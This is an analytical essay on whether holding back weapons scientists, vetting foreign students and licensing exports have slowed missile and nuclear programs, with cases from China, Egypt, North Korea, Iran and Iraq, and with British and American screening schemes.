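Holding Qian in Los Angeles probably delayed China's missile program by much less than five years. China was fighting the Korean War until mid-1953, and it had no missile institute, few suitable factories and no missile to copy. The Soviet Union agreed to supply missiles and specialists only in 1957, and the first ballistic missile China built and launched, in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet design. For much of the time Qian spent in Los Angeles, a lack of equipment held China back more than a lack of people.

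Holding Qian back probably still caused some delay, because he helped start the program. In 1956, within about a year of his return, he became the first head of the defence ministry's new missile institute. If he had returned in 1950, he might have persuaded the leadership sooner and had a trained staff ready when the Soviet missiles arrived, though nobody can say whether a government at war would have listened.

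The attempt to make Qian's knowledge obsolete seems to have failed. Cut off from secret work, he turned to control theory, the study of how machines correct their own errors. In 1954 he published *Engineering Cybernetics*, a textbook that engineers in several countries used. Missile guidance depends on the same theory. He also knew how to organise a large research project, and such tacit knowledge goes out of date slowly.

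#### What the release gave China

As head of the institute, Qian oversaw China's first generation of nuclear missiles, the Dongfeng series. According to an account hosted by Seton Hall University, the case hurt American defence because the United States lost a first-class adviser to China.

Qian brought China general skill and leadership, but much of the hardware came from elsewhere. China's first intercontinental missile, whose development started in 1965, apparently used Soviet rocket engines. A 1999 congressional report exaggerated what he took with him, claiming that he had spied for China and given it the secrets of the Titan, an American intercontinental missile. The Space Review's *Is a secret a lie if it just isn’t true?* (2008) points out that Qian lost his clearance in 1950 and left in September 1955, a month before work on the Titan began. No evidence of spying has emerged either.

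Delay is the outcome that fits best, and it was probably short. Dan Kimball, the Navy under secretary who had tried to keep Qian in the country, later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Kimball's complaint was that the United States had driven Qian out, not that it had let him go too early. By most accounts, Qian had applied for American citizenship in 1949, although his wife later denied it. The State Department even wrote in a June 1954 telegram that he no longer wished to leave. If that was true, the United States might have kept him for good by giving him his work back.

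### German rocket engineers in Egypt

In July 1962, Egypt test-fired four rockets, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser boasted that they could reach any target south of Beirut, which included all of Israel. Nasser wanted missiles that did not depend on the West or the Soviet Union, so he had hired German engineers, some of whom had worked on the Nazi rocket program. They built the rockets at a military site called Factory 333. The program's main weakness was that Egypt had no reliable way to steer the rockets to a target and few engineers of its own who could develop one.

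West Germany had little legal power over the engineers. Its laws controlled weapons made at home or exported, but a citizen was free to take a job abroad, even at a rocket factory. The government could pressure people whose jobs it funded. Eugen Sänger, who ran a rocket research institute in Stuttgart, gave up his consulting for Egypt in 1961 after officials in Bonn objected, but his colleague Wolfgang Pilz moved to Egypt and became one of the program's leaders.

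Without waiting for Bonn to act, Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, began a campaign of letter bombs and abduction against the Germans and their suppliers in August 1962. The head of a Munich firm that bought parts for the program disappeared that September. In November, one parcel bomb badly injured Pilz's secretary and another killed five Egyptians at the factory. In March 1963, Swiss police arrested two men for threatening the daughter of a guidance expert. Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, feared the campaign would damage relations with West Germany, which was secretly sending Israel arms. He demanded the resignation of Mossad's chief, Isser Harel, and the campaign effectively ended.

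The arrests prompted members of the West German parliament to revive the idea of a law requiring citizens to get permission to work on weapons abroad. Critics raised concerns about the constitutional freedom to choose one's work and about damage to relations with Arab states, and parliament never passed the bill. Even if it had passed, the engineers were already in Cairo by then. The law could have threatened them with prosecution when they came home, which might have given some of them a reason to stay away.

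Meanwhile, the West German aerospace industry was growing again and needed experienced people. Firms and institutes offered the engineers jobs at home, with the government's encouragement and reportedly at Israel's request, and many accepted. By one account, the campaign and diplomatic pressure had driven the scientists out by the end of 1963, but according to others, leading figures, including Pilz, left as late as 1965.

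The dates when the engineers left help show what ended the foreign help. Fear would be a good explanation if they had all gone by the end of 1963, but the job offers are a better one if the leaders stayed until 1965, about two years after the bombs stopped. The later date seems more likely, partly because Israel's spy in Cairo, Wolfgang Lotz, was still working against the program when Egypt arrested him in 1965. The proposed law had the least effect, although the prospect of it may have made an offer from Munich look more attractive.

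The causes cannot be separated completely. An engineer who has received a parcel bomb will probably accept a lower salary to go home, so the threats may have made the offers cheaper. Egypt also had less money to pay its engineers because it was spending heavily on its war in Yemen. But with threats alone, a man such as Pilz had to choose between danger in Cairo and unemployment in Germany, and he chose Cairo until he had something better.

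Of the four programs, Egypt's came closest to being stopped. It never produced a missile with usable guidance, but Egypt bought Scuds, a type of short-range Soviet missile, and fired some at Israeli forces in 1973. The loss of the engineers ended Egyptian production and led Egypt to buy from a foreign supplier instead. This left Nasser's successors dependent on Moscow, which he had wanted to avoid.

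### Missile designers at a Moscow airport

North Korea reportedly obtained its first Scuds from Egypt, and its engineers took them apart and learned to copy them. By the early 1990s they were working on the Nodong, a larger missile with a range of about 1,000 kilometres. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea’s Missile Trade and Developments* cites a Pentagon analyst who speculated in 1992 that the country would need a good deal of foreign technology to finish the Nodong, especially for guidance.

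The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and its missile designers were poor. In February 1992, a Russian named Anatoliy Rubtsov began recruiting specialists in Miass, a city in the Urals. The Makeyev Design Bureau there was responsible for Scuds and Soviet submarine missiles. Rubtsov posed as a government official but worked for North Korea, and he offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month. In August, ten of the recruits flew to North Korea to check that the offer was real.

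On 15 October 1992, Russian police stopped 32 engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport as they prepared to fly to North Korea. They stopped a second group on 5 November, bringing the total to 64. The authorities kept the first group at a rest house near Moscow for two months and then sent them back to Miass. Russia's deputy foreign minister threatened to suspend diplomatic relations with North Korea, and in January 1993 Pyongyang promised not to employ Russian missile and nuclear scientists.

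The main event is well established, but the details are less certain. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests*, published in 2000, described the detention of more than 60 specialists as undisputed. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, a reprint of a Washington Post report, dates the arrests to the summer of 1993 and includes family members in the total of about 60, so the number of designers may have been much smaller. South Korean radio reported that officials had stopped 36 nuclear physicists at the airport in Khabarovsk, in Russia's far east, but the airport reportedly had no scheduled flights to North Korea. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea Missile Chronology* (2010) warns that public sources on secret military programs often conflict.

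Moscow had political reasons to stop the engineers from boarding the plane. Radchenko (2015), in *Russia's Policy in the Run-Up to the First North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, describes how quickly Russia's relations with South Korea were improving at the time. A Russian government that valued North Korea more might have let the engineers go.

#### Did the arrests slow North Korea down?

North Korea tested the Nodong despite the arrests. In late May 1993, less than seven months after the second group was arrested, it launched four missiles, and observers thought two of them were Nodongs. One missile travelled about 500 kilometres. North Korea had reportedly attempted a first launch in June 1992, before any of the arrests, so the design was already well advanced. The engineers who were stopped can't have been essential, at least for this missile.

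Others may have got through. The ten who had visited in August 1992 had plenty of time to pass on advice, and a designer travelling alone through a third country would have been much harder to notice than a party of 32. In 2000, John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told the Los Angeles Times that "the paper trail ended eight years ago", while other experts believed that Russian help had continued. The paper trail could also have ended because the recruiters became more careful after 1992.

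Later missiles are better evidence of what the arrests may have achieved. In 1992, the Makeyev bureau was trying to sell former submarine missiles to Western partners as space launchers. A missile that North Korea launched in June 2016 appears to use the engine and many features of one of those designs, according to The Daily Beast's *N. Korea Missiles May Be Based on Soviet Designs, Documents Suggest*, which summarises the Post's report. The Post called the evidence partly circumstantial. Shuster (2018), in *Did Ukrainian Scientists Arm North Korea's Nuclear Power?*, reports that North Korea could not launch warheads at all without Russian or Ukrainian technology.

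Drawings and engines can cross a border without the people who made them. North Korea tested the Makeyev-like missile repeatedly in 2016, and nearly every launch failed, roughly as one would expect if the country had the design but lacked the designers' tacit knowledge. If that explains the failures, the airport police may have helped delay this missile by years, though lack of money, famine and North Korea's preference for simpler missiles could also explain the gap between 1992 and 2016.

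The arrests had a clearer effect by exposing the recruitment effort. They revealed a recruiter, a pay scale and the kind of expert North Korea lacked, and gave Moscow grounds for its protest. Quietly refusing the men exit papers in Miass would have kept them at home just as well but revealed much less to the outside world.

### Paying scientists to stay at home

A Russian expert who spoke about the case in February 1993 blamed low wages. The men went back to the same wages after their two months at the rest house. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to deal with that problem across the former Soviet weapons complex. It paid weapons scientists for civilian research at their own institutes. A similar centre for Ukraine followed in 1993, with money from the United States, Canada and Sweden.

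The Moscow centre began work only in 1994, too late to influence Rubtsov's recruits. It eventually funded more than 2,000 projects involving tens of thousands of scientists. Much of the money went directly to the scientists, tax-free, so their institutes could not keep it.

A rough calculation shows why this looked like a bargain. To match North Korea's offer to all 64 people, a donor would have had to pay:

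64 × $1,500 × 12 ≈ $1.2 million a year at the lowest wage

64 × $4,000 × 12 ≈ $3.1 million a year at the highest

The real cost per person was lower, because most people will accept less money to stay with their families and colleagues than to move to Pyongyang. But a donor doesn't know which 64 people a recruiter will approach, so it has to pay many scientists who would never have left. This makes the cost of each departure prevented much higher than these figures suggest.

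Evidence that the grants worked comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, which Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in the journal *International Security* in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. The survey recorded only what scientists said they would do, and those who won grants may have had better prospects at home to begin with. Still, it is more direct evidence than exists for most exit bans.

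The US Government Accountability Office was more critical in its 2007 review of a similar Department of Energy program. It found that more than half of the scientists paid in the projects it examined had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. By then the Russian economy had recovered, and many institutes no longer considered their staff likely to leave. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw from the Moscow centre, which later moved to Kazakhstan. The grants were most useful in the 1990s, when a few hundred dollars a month could persuade a physicist not to leave.

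### Vyacheslav Danilenko in Iran

Grants and airport police both depend on someone noticing that a scientist is about to do weapons work. In November 2011, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, reported that a foreign expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, "ostensibly" to help it make nanodiamonds (quoted on the blog Phronesisaical, 2011). He also lectured there on the physics of explosions. According to a member state, he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons program. The Washington Post identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko.

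Nanodiamonds are tiny diamonds that form when explosives go off in a closed chamber and the pressure squeezes carbon into crystals. Manufacturers use them in polishes and lubricants. One type of nuclear bomb also relies on carefully shaped explosions. A shell of explosive surrounds a core of uranium or plutonium and must go off at many points at almost the same instant, so that the shock wave compresses the core evenly. The bomb's designers need a system to set off the explosive and instruments to check the timing.

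Albright, Brannan and colleagues (2011) report in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* that the IAEA saw "strong indications" that a foreign expert had assisted Iran's work. The agency said it had confirmed his presence in Iran through three separate routes, including a meeting with him, but what he taught there was not well established.

Danilenko denied any part in building a weapon. "I am not a nuclear scientist," he told the newspaper Kommersant, as quoted in The World's *Vyacheslav Danilenko Russian scientist denies helping Iran build bomb* (2016). He called himself "a computer dummy" and said he had only taught Iranian students to make synthetic diamonds, according to Maher's *Russian Scientist Denies Helping Iran's Nuclear Program* (2011).

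Porter (2011), in *IAEA's "Soviet Nuclear Scientist" Never Worked on Weapons*, argued that Danilenko had worked only on nanodiamonds from the start of his research career. The IAEA had also suggested a link between Danilenko and a steel chamber at Parchin, a military site near Tehran, where it suspected that Iran had tested explosives. A former inspector rejected the agency's claim about the chamber, according to Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011).

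Porter's account of Danilenko's career is hard to accept. Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko Background Research and Proliferation Concerns*, searched the open scientific literature and found that Danilenko had spent almost thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet nuclear weapons centre, where he worked on explosions that converge inwards and on ways to measure them. Gorwitz established that Danilenko had relevant knowledge, but not that he passed it on. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, which makes his Iranian hosts' interest in him easier to understand. Even so, he may have believed he was teaching people to make diamonds.

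#### Why nobody stopped him

An officer who questioned Danilenko at Kyiv or Moscow airport in 1996 would have found a man with a genuine passport, an invitation and a commercial product to explain his trip. A search of his luggage would probably have turned up papers on nanodiamonds, but the knowledge that mattered was in his head. The Security Council imposed its first restrictions connected with Iran's nuclear work only ten years later.

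A travel ban on everyone with Danilenko's skills would have been too broad, because engineers use controlled explosions in mining, metalworking and diamond production. A government could instead restrict people who once held nuclear secrets, as Russia does by limiting foreign travel for some of them. But the break-up of the Soviet Union complicated such controls. Global Issues calls Danilenko a Ukrainian, and an officer in Kyiv could make little use of a list of former weapons staff kept in Moscow.

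Information about his hosts could have distinguished his trip from an ordinary business visit. If an intelligence service had known that they also worked on detonators, it could have warned him or his government. He might then have cancelled if he sincerely thought he was selling diamond technology, and if he knew otherwise, he could no longer have claimed ignorance. The warning would have had to come early in the roughly six years he lectured, because his students could carry on without him. The IAEA published its account nine years after he left. His visits eventually helped to expose Iran's work on explosives, but no restriction had stopped or delayed that work.

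### How many experts the program needs, and what else they could do

Holding back scientists works best against a program that depends on a handful of people whose knowledge the rest of the staff have not yet learned. Egypt's program fit this description because it had money and a factory but few engineers who could replace the Germans. China, by contrast, had other scientists trained abroad and, from 1957, Soviet specialists. North Korea could already build Scuds. Iran had its own physicists and explosives engineers, though a visiting lecturer might have saved them months or years of experiments.

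The number of substitutes matters as much as the number of people stopped. Suppose a program needs four guidance experts and ten are willing to come. A government that stops six of them has a 60% success rate at the airport, but the program still gets its four. If the government stops a seventh, the program falls short. The figure of 64 at Sheremetyevo is therefore weak evidence about North Korea's missiles, because a few designers who took a different flight might have been enough.

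The restriction also becomes less effective over time, because each expert who arrives trains others and the program needs him less every year. Qian spent part of his time training successors, and he had probably stopped contributing to the missiles himself by the 1970s, if not earlier.

A better offer makes fewer experts willing to leave, and it can also win over people who have already left, as it did in Egypt. An exit ban has to catch every attempt to leave, but a scientist with a good job at home may never try. Qian had such a job until the United States took it away in 1950. The designers from Miass had no comparable offer in 1992. Better pay is less effective with people committed to a cause, and it probably would not have kept A. Q. Khan in the Netherlands, which he left in 1975 to work on Pakistan's bomb. A rich program can also outbid the employer at home, as a Chinese chip project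 reportedly did when it recruited former engineers of the Dutch machine maker ASML.

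## Does refusing foreign students and researchers deny a program its knowledge?

A program that cannot hire foreign experts can send its own people abroad to learn. A doctoral student spends three or four years in a laboratory, long enough to pick up some tacit knowledge to take home. Several governments therefore vet foreign students and researchers before they start work in sensitive subjects. Vetting students is harder than stopping a missile designer at an airport, because a 23-year-old usually has no past weapons work to discover and may not yet know who will employ him.

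### How Britain vets an applicant

Suppose an Indian engineer wins a place at a British university for a doctorate in composite materials, which are used in both wind turbines and missiles. She needs a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which Britain's foreign ministry has run since 2007. The scheme covers postgraduate study and research in subjects that could help with advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and some other friendly countries are exempt.

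The FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* requires applicants to get a code for their subject from the university and then fill in a free online form. They list their previous studies, jobs, publications, funding and two referees, explain any gaps in their employment, and describe their project. Officials check these details against academic and official records, and refuse applicants whose details they cannot confirm.

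They also weigh two risks, according to a First-tier Tribunal ruling on a freedom of information dispute about the scheme. The technology risk is how far the training could help a weapons program. The background risk concerns the applicant, including her nationality and any international measures that apply to it. A Denials Committee handles the harder cases.

The ministry aims to decide within 30 working days. If it approves her, she has six months to use the certificate in a visa application, and she needs a new certificate if her supervisor changes. If it refuses her, she can appeal or immediately apply to another university, but she must wait 90 days before trying again for the same course at the same university.

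The scheme has some gaps. Most undergraduates and researchers who hold a Global Talent visa for their job don't need a certificate. A citizen of both Iran and Canada can use the Canadian passport. The checks also depend partly on records from the applicant's own country, and a state that can issue a false passport can also supply a false employer and a referee who will vouch for the applicant.

The UK government's annual export control report for 2025 gives the latest decisions. The table's figures for the early years are those the ministry released in the freedom of information case.

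| Period and group | Approved | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 to March 2010, students | 21,870 | 193 | 0.9% |
| 2025, students | 23,999 | 997 | 4.0% |
| 2025, researchers | 4,371 | 346 | 7.3% |
| 2025, all | 28,370 | 1,343 | 4.5% |

The overall refusal rate is about five times what it was, but Britain extended the scheme to advanced conventional weapons in 2020 and to researchers in 2021. Officials now judge a different group of applicants against a wider set of concerns, so the higher rate doesn't show that more weapons scientists are applying.

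There were 19,300 applications in 2017, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office. The number had passed 49,000 before the end of 2022, according to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2022). It fell to about 35,000 in 2025.

Ministers and universities disagree about delays. Only 670 of the 33,945 applications received by mid-November 2025 took longer than 30 working days, according to Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). But the Russell Group, which represents large research universities, surveyed 1,450 students and staff and found an average wait of 10 weeks, according to Times Higher Education's *PhD students ‘shunning UK over tardy security checks’* (2023). The survey followed the peak in applications, and people who had waited a long time were probably keener to answer it.

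Even a 2% delay rate affects hundreds of people, and a project may depend on one of them. In a January 2026 speech, the member of parliament Wendy Chamberlain described waits of up to six months at the University of St Andrews (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She had also heard of companies that pulled out of university projects because they could not wait any longer. When she rang the foreign ministry's helpline about one case, the staff didn't know what the scheme was.

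### American visas and Proclamation 10043

An American consular officer interviews the student. If the student's field is on a list of sensitive technologies, the officer can send the case to Washington for other agencies to check. The officer can also refuse a visa to anyone they reasonably believe is coming to break export control law.

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued in May 2020, added a test for Chinese citizens who apply for F or J visas, the usual types for students and exchange visitors, as graduate students or researchers. The visa officer looks for a tie to any Chinese organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", the Chinese state's effort to turn foreign technology to military use. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* lists past or present funding, employment and study among the ties that count. An applicant with such a tie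 can still get a visa under an exception. The text on the USC US-China Institute's website includes exceptions for fields that would not contribute to military-civil fusion and for people whose entry serves the national interest.

When the policy began, unnamed officials told reporters that it could affect 3,000 to 5,000 students, according to CSET's *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September 2020, The Express Tribune reported in *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). In 2021, consular officers refused 1,964 visas under the proclamation, and only 47 of those applicants later overcame the refusal, according to The PIE News. These counts leave out students who expected a refusal and never applied.

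Britain's scheme assesses the course and the person together, whereas the proclamation relies heavily on where the person has been. This makes the officer's job quicker, but the test may exclude a graduate of a military-linked university who wants to design bridges, and it passes a graduate of an ordinary university whom a weapons laboratory will hire in five years. The US government has not defined which organisations count. *Students hit out at US visa refusals*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes a Cornell University vice-provost who complained to the secretary of state of "unclear, localized interpretations" at consulates in China.

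In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively" revoke the visas of some Chinese students (Ma and Binkley, 2025, *Marco Rubio says State Department will start to ‘aggressively’ revoke visas*). His department would not estimate how many, according to News From The States. Three months later, Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Proclamation 10043 remained in force after Rubio's announcement, according to a notice from the University of Connecticut.

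For Iranians, the field of study now hardly matters. Iran is under a full entry ban, according to the law firm Fredrikson, and since January 2026 full or partial bans have covered 39 countries. Both kinds block F and J visas, Higher Ed Dive reported. On 14 September 2026, a federal judge paused a separate rule that would have admitted all F and J students for a fixed period and forced some to apply for more time, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*.

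### UN limits and the Dutch case

UN Security Council resolutions limit the training of Iranians and North Koreans. Resolution 1737 of 2006 called on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in disciplines that would contribute to sensitive nuclear work or nuclear missiles. The clause lapsed in January 2016 under the nuclear agreement and returned in September 2025 with the disputed snapback of UN sanctions. The rule for North Koreans is stricter. Resolution 2270 of March 2016 requires states to prevent such teaching and names subjects, including advanced physics, aerospace engineering and advanced computer simulation. That November, Resolution 2321 added more branches of engineering and suspended most scientific cooperation with North Korea.

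Cooperation can continue if the UN's sanctions committee approves it or, in less sensitive fields, if a government tells the committee that the work will not break the sanctions. Hammond (2023), in *Science and Sanctions*, describes how his own project used the second route. He studies Mount Paektu, a volcano on the border between North Korea and China, with scientists from both countries. The project took 18 months to start after winning funding, and has needed 16 requests for licences or exemptions. The British and American governments refused to let his team take sensitive magnetometers, which can help detect submarines, and Britain later refused basic equipment such as laptops.

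A government can examine North Korean projects one by one because there are so few of them. Hammond counted 15 papers that North Korean scientists published with British scientists between 2012 and 2022, and 38 that they published with Americans. Russian and American scientists published 5,736 papers together in 2022 alone.

In 2008 the Netherlands barred Iranians, including Dutch citizens who also held Iranian nationality, from certain master's courses and nuclear sites unless they obtained an exemption. Several of the people affected sued. A court in The Hague ruled in 2010 that the measure was discriminatory, and the Dutch Supreme Court agreed in 2012. The UN resolution had left governments free to choose how to prevent the training, and the Dutch state had not justified singling out everyone of one nationality.

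The ruling did not rule out assessing applicants individually. Britain does so, but can still count nationality against an applicant. The freedom of information case was about whether outsiders could see refusals broken down by nationality and subject. In that case, the Information Commissioner pointed out that British equality law has an exemption for national security, although any discrimination under it must be proportionate. The ministry argued that the breakdown could reveal which countries it suspected and which courses were worth targeting, and the tribunal agreed to keep it secret.

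### What weapons scientists learned abroad

Iraq is the clearest case of a country whose weapons programs benefited from study abroad. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led the effort to enrich uranium for a bomb, had a doctorate in physics from the University of Birmingham. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge work, had studied in Colorado. Rihab Taha, a leading figure in the biological weapons program, had a doctorate in plant disease from the University of East Anglia.

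Even careful screening would probably have let all three in. Jafar finished his doctorate in the 1960s, before Iraq had a nuclear weapons program. Taha's research looked useful to farmers. The knowledge they took home was general. It helped them lead laboratories and judge technical options, but Iraq still had to buy centrifuge designs and parts in Europe.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow looked for a similar pattern across many countries in a statistical study, *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). The IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes through fellowships, training courses, visiting experts and equipment. Brown and Kaplow separated aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making fuel and handling it after use, from aid for purposes such as medicine and farming. After allowing for other likely causes, they found that countries that received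 fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

This result may partly reflect what governments already wanted, since a government considering a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle aid. The data also combine training with equipment and advice, so they cannot show what a fellowship alone contributes. The finding is still useful to screeners because it suggests that the subject of the training matters more than the amount.

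*North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations* (2018), a study from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, examined scientific papers that North Koreans wrote with foreign colleagues between 1958 and April 2018. At least 100 of the papers had identifiable significance for dual-use technology, weapons of mass destruction or other military purposes. Chinese scientists were the most frequent partners, so a stricter visa policy in Britain or the United States would have made little difference.

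A joint paper by a North Korean and a foreign scientist shows that they worked together on a subject, but not what either learned or whether the work reached a weapons laboratory. It also makes the North Korean's name, institute and speciality public, and outsiders lose this source of information if the collaboration ends.

### Training at home

Some of Iran's suspected weapons scientists did their advanced training in Iran. Bodetti and Lincy (2020), in *The Academic Pipeline to Iran's Nuclear Program*, traced the careers of several whom the United States had sanctioned. Sa'id Borji, an explosives expert, earned his doctorate at Malek Ashtar University, which belongs to Iran's defence ministry. Ali Mehdipour Omrani earned his at a civilian university in Tehran and allegedly did the research for it at the Parchin military site. Some of these details are uncertain because they come from dissident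 groups that want to overthrow the Iranian government. If they are accurate, Iran could by then give weapons scientists both a doctorate and practical experience without sending them abroad.

Bodetti and Lincy's examples also show that lists of suspect universities can be unreliable. In 2020 Japan's warning list included 13 Iranian academic institutions. The EU, Australia and Canada had sanctioned Shahid Beheshti University, but the United States had not. An applicant from that university could therefore face a serious obstacle in one country but not in another.

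Home training has grown faster still in China. In 2021 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, projected that Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2025, nearly twice the American number. The number of doctorates is a poor measure of their quality, and a student who joins a world-class laboratory abroad may still learn things that can't be learned at home. But there are probably fewer subjects like that now, and a Chinese weapons institute can recruit from tens of thousands of people who never needed an American visa. Many of China's AI researchers have also trained entirely in China.

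North Korea has far fewer resources, but sanctions have not stopped it from teaching. In Mehra's *Standing Up To Sanctions*, Chan-Mo Park, chancellor of Pyongyang University of Science and Technology, says North Koreans are very strong in mathematics and programming because they need efficient algorithms to make up for poor hardware. He has an interest in praising his students, but his claim is plausible because sanctions are least able to restrict subjects that need little equipment.

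The idea that universities are a minor source of military technology goes back at least to the Cold War. In 1982, a US National Academy of Sciences panel that had received classified briefings on what the Soviet Union had acquired published *Scientific Communication and National Security*. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union had gained a good deal of American technology, but very little of it through open science and university exchanges. Spying and purchases, legal and illegal, mattered much more. Soviet factories needed to know how to make components reliably, and that knowledge was more common in companies than in universities.

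The Soviet Union let few of its scientists travel abroad, and it chose and monitored those who did. The United States now has more than 250,000 Chinese students, and its universities do more work close to commercial and military use than they did in 1982. The panel's finding is therefore weaker evidence about China today than about the Soviet Union.

### The cost of turning people away

Economists have measured what happens when the United States refuses skilled workers, but not when it refuses suspected weapons scientists. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Britta Glennon studied the H-1B visa, which companies use to hire foreign graduates. The total number of visas available to most companies each year fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, and in some later years a lottery decided who got one. Glennon compared the responses of companies that relied more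 on these visas with those of companies that relied on them less, then checked the result using the lotteries, because they assigned visas by chance.

For each visa refused, multinational companies hired about 0.4 people abroad, and the most international of them hired about 0.9. Many of these jobs went to China, India and Canada, and the effect was strongest in research-intensive work. A university cannot move a laboratory to Canada as easily as a software company can open an office there, but a refused student can easily move to a Canadian university.

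The China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign from 2018 to 2022, cast suspicion on people already in the country. It was meant to catch economic spies, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues used the addresses on scientific papers to track where scientists of Chinese descent worked. They found that departures from the United States rose markedly after the campaign began, and that a growing share of those who left went to China. Of the Chinese-American academics they surveyed, 61% had thought about leaving.

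Fear of investigation was probably not the only reason. The pandemic began in the middle of the period, and Chinese universities were offering better jobs and laboratories. Even so, American suspicion may have helped send experienced scientists to China, as it did with Qian Xuesen.

Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues examined the wider effects of tension between the United States and China in *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024). Between 2016 and 2019, Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral program, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. More of them went to other English-speaking countries instead. Scientists in China cited American research less, but their average productivity did not appear to suffer, while the average productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2% to 6%. These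 averages suggest that the tension hurt American science more than Chinese science, though a single secret laboratory in China could still have been harmed.

Broad bans on cooperation also move research to other partners. After Western governments cut scientific ties with Russia in 2022, Hammond compared papers on permafrost, the frozen ground that covers much of Russia. In a year, the number of papers with Russian authors fell by 19% among those with funding from countries that had imposed a ban and rose by 32% among those with Chinese funding. But Chinese permafrost research was already growing quickly, and one year of data during a war and a pandemic is limited evidence.

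### Could a few refusals be worth it?

Defenders of screening can accept most of this evidence. Glennon studied a visa for ordinary skilled workers, and the China Initiative frightened people in every field. Britain's scheme covers only sensitive subjects and refuses fewer than one applicant in 20. If one of those refused would have become another Jafar, the refusals might be worth the loss of many good students. Seema Malhotra, the minister who answered Chamberlain in January 2026, argued that nobody can take back sensitive knowledge once it has been shared.

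The argument depends on how likely the applicant is to help a weapons program, and on how much of the knowledge the program could get elsewhere. A refusal is worthwhile if

chance of helping a program × share of the harm that refusal prevents × total harm > cost of refusal

Suppose, with invented figures, that refusing an innocent applicant costs £100,000 in lost research, and that a person who helps a program does £1 billion of harm. If the program could find most of the knowledge elsewhere, so that refusal prevents only 10% of the harm, the break-even chance is

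£100,000 ÷ (10% × £1 billion) = 1 in 1,000

At that rate, Britain's 1,343 refusals in 2025 would be worthwhile if they included one or two people who would have helped a program. But if a dozen other countries teach the subject equally well, refusal may prevent only 0.1% of the harm. The break-even chance then rises to 1 in 10, so more than 130 of the 1,343 would have to be people who would have helped a program. This calculation also leaves out the harm from delays to applicants whom Britain approves and the loss of good students who never apply.

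The 1982 panel proposed restricting only technologies that were developing quickly, had direct military uses, would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit, and were not available from other countries with weaker controls. The last condition rules out many technologies. It also means that Britain could make its refusals more effective by persuading other countries with good laboratories to refuse the same people.

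Testing whether refusals work would require following applicants for about ten years after the decision. The best test would compare applicants whom officials narrowly approved with those they narrowly refused, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. If most of those refused found an equally good place in Canada or Germany, the displacement share would be high and the refusals would have achieved little. The uneven decisions that Cornell complained of could also help, because different consulates may have given similar students different answers.

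Public records could supply much of this. Theses, papers and patents show where a scientist trained and who employed him, until he starts secret work. Researchers would still need the names of people who were refused, and someone in government would have to check both groups against intelligence on weapons programs. They could do this under secrecy rules and publish only the rates. UK Parliament's *China* (2023) records that Britain does not release even its refusals by country. When a member of parliament asked in 2022 how effective the scheme was, the minister replied with the number of applications and called the scheme "an essential tool".

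## Did export controls stop covert nuclear and missile programs or move their purchasing?

Scientists who have trained abroad still need equipment, and most nuclear weapons programs bought much of it from foreign companies. Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, counted roughly two dozen countries that had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons over fifty years, and concluded that almost all of them had relied on foreign supplies in important ways. Export licensing by itself mostly changed where and how programs bought equipment, even though equipment should be easier to control than skills because customs officers can inspect it. Licensing achieved more against Iraq after 1991 and against the Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq developed together, where other governments had inspectors inside the buyer's country or leverage over the buyer.

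### What a licensing officer can check

Suppose a company in Massachusetts receives an order for 100 pressure transducers, which measure gas pressure in chip factories and uranium enrichment plants. The company first looks them up on its government's control list. Many such lists follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sorts goods into three classes, according to Spector's *Outlawing State-Sponsored Nuclear-Procurement Programs and Pursuing Recovery of Misappropriated Nuclear Goods* (2016). Equipment made specially for nuclear use needs a licence and, in most countries, may go only to sites that the IAEA inspects. Dual-use goods above a stated level of performance also need a licence, but those below it usually don't.

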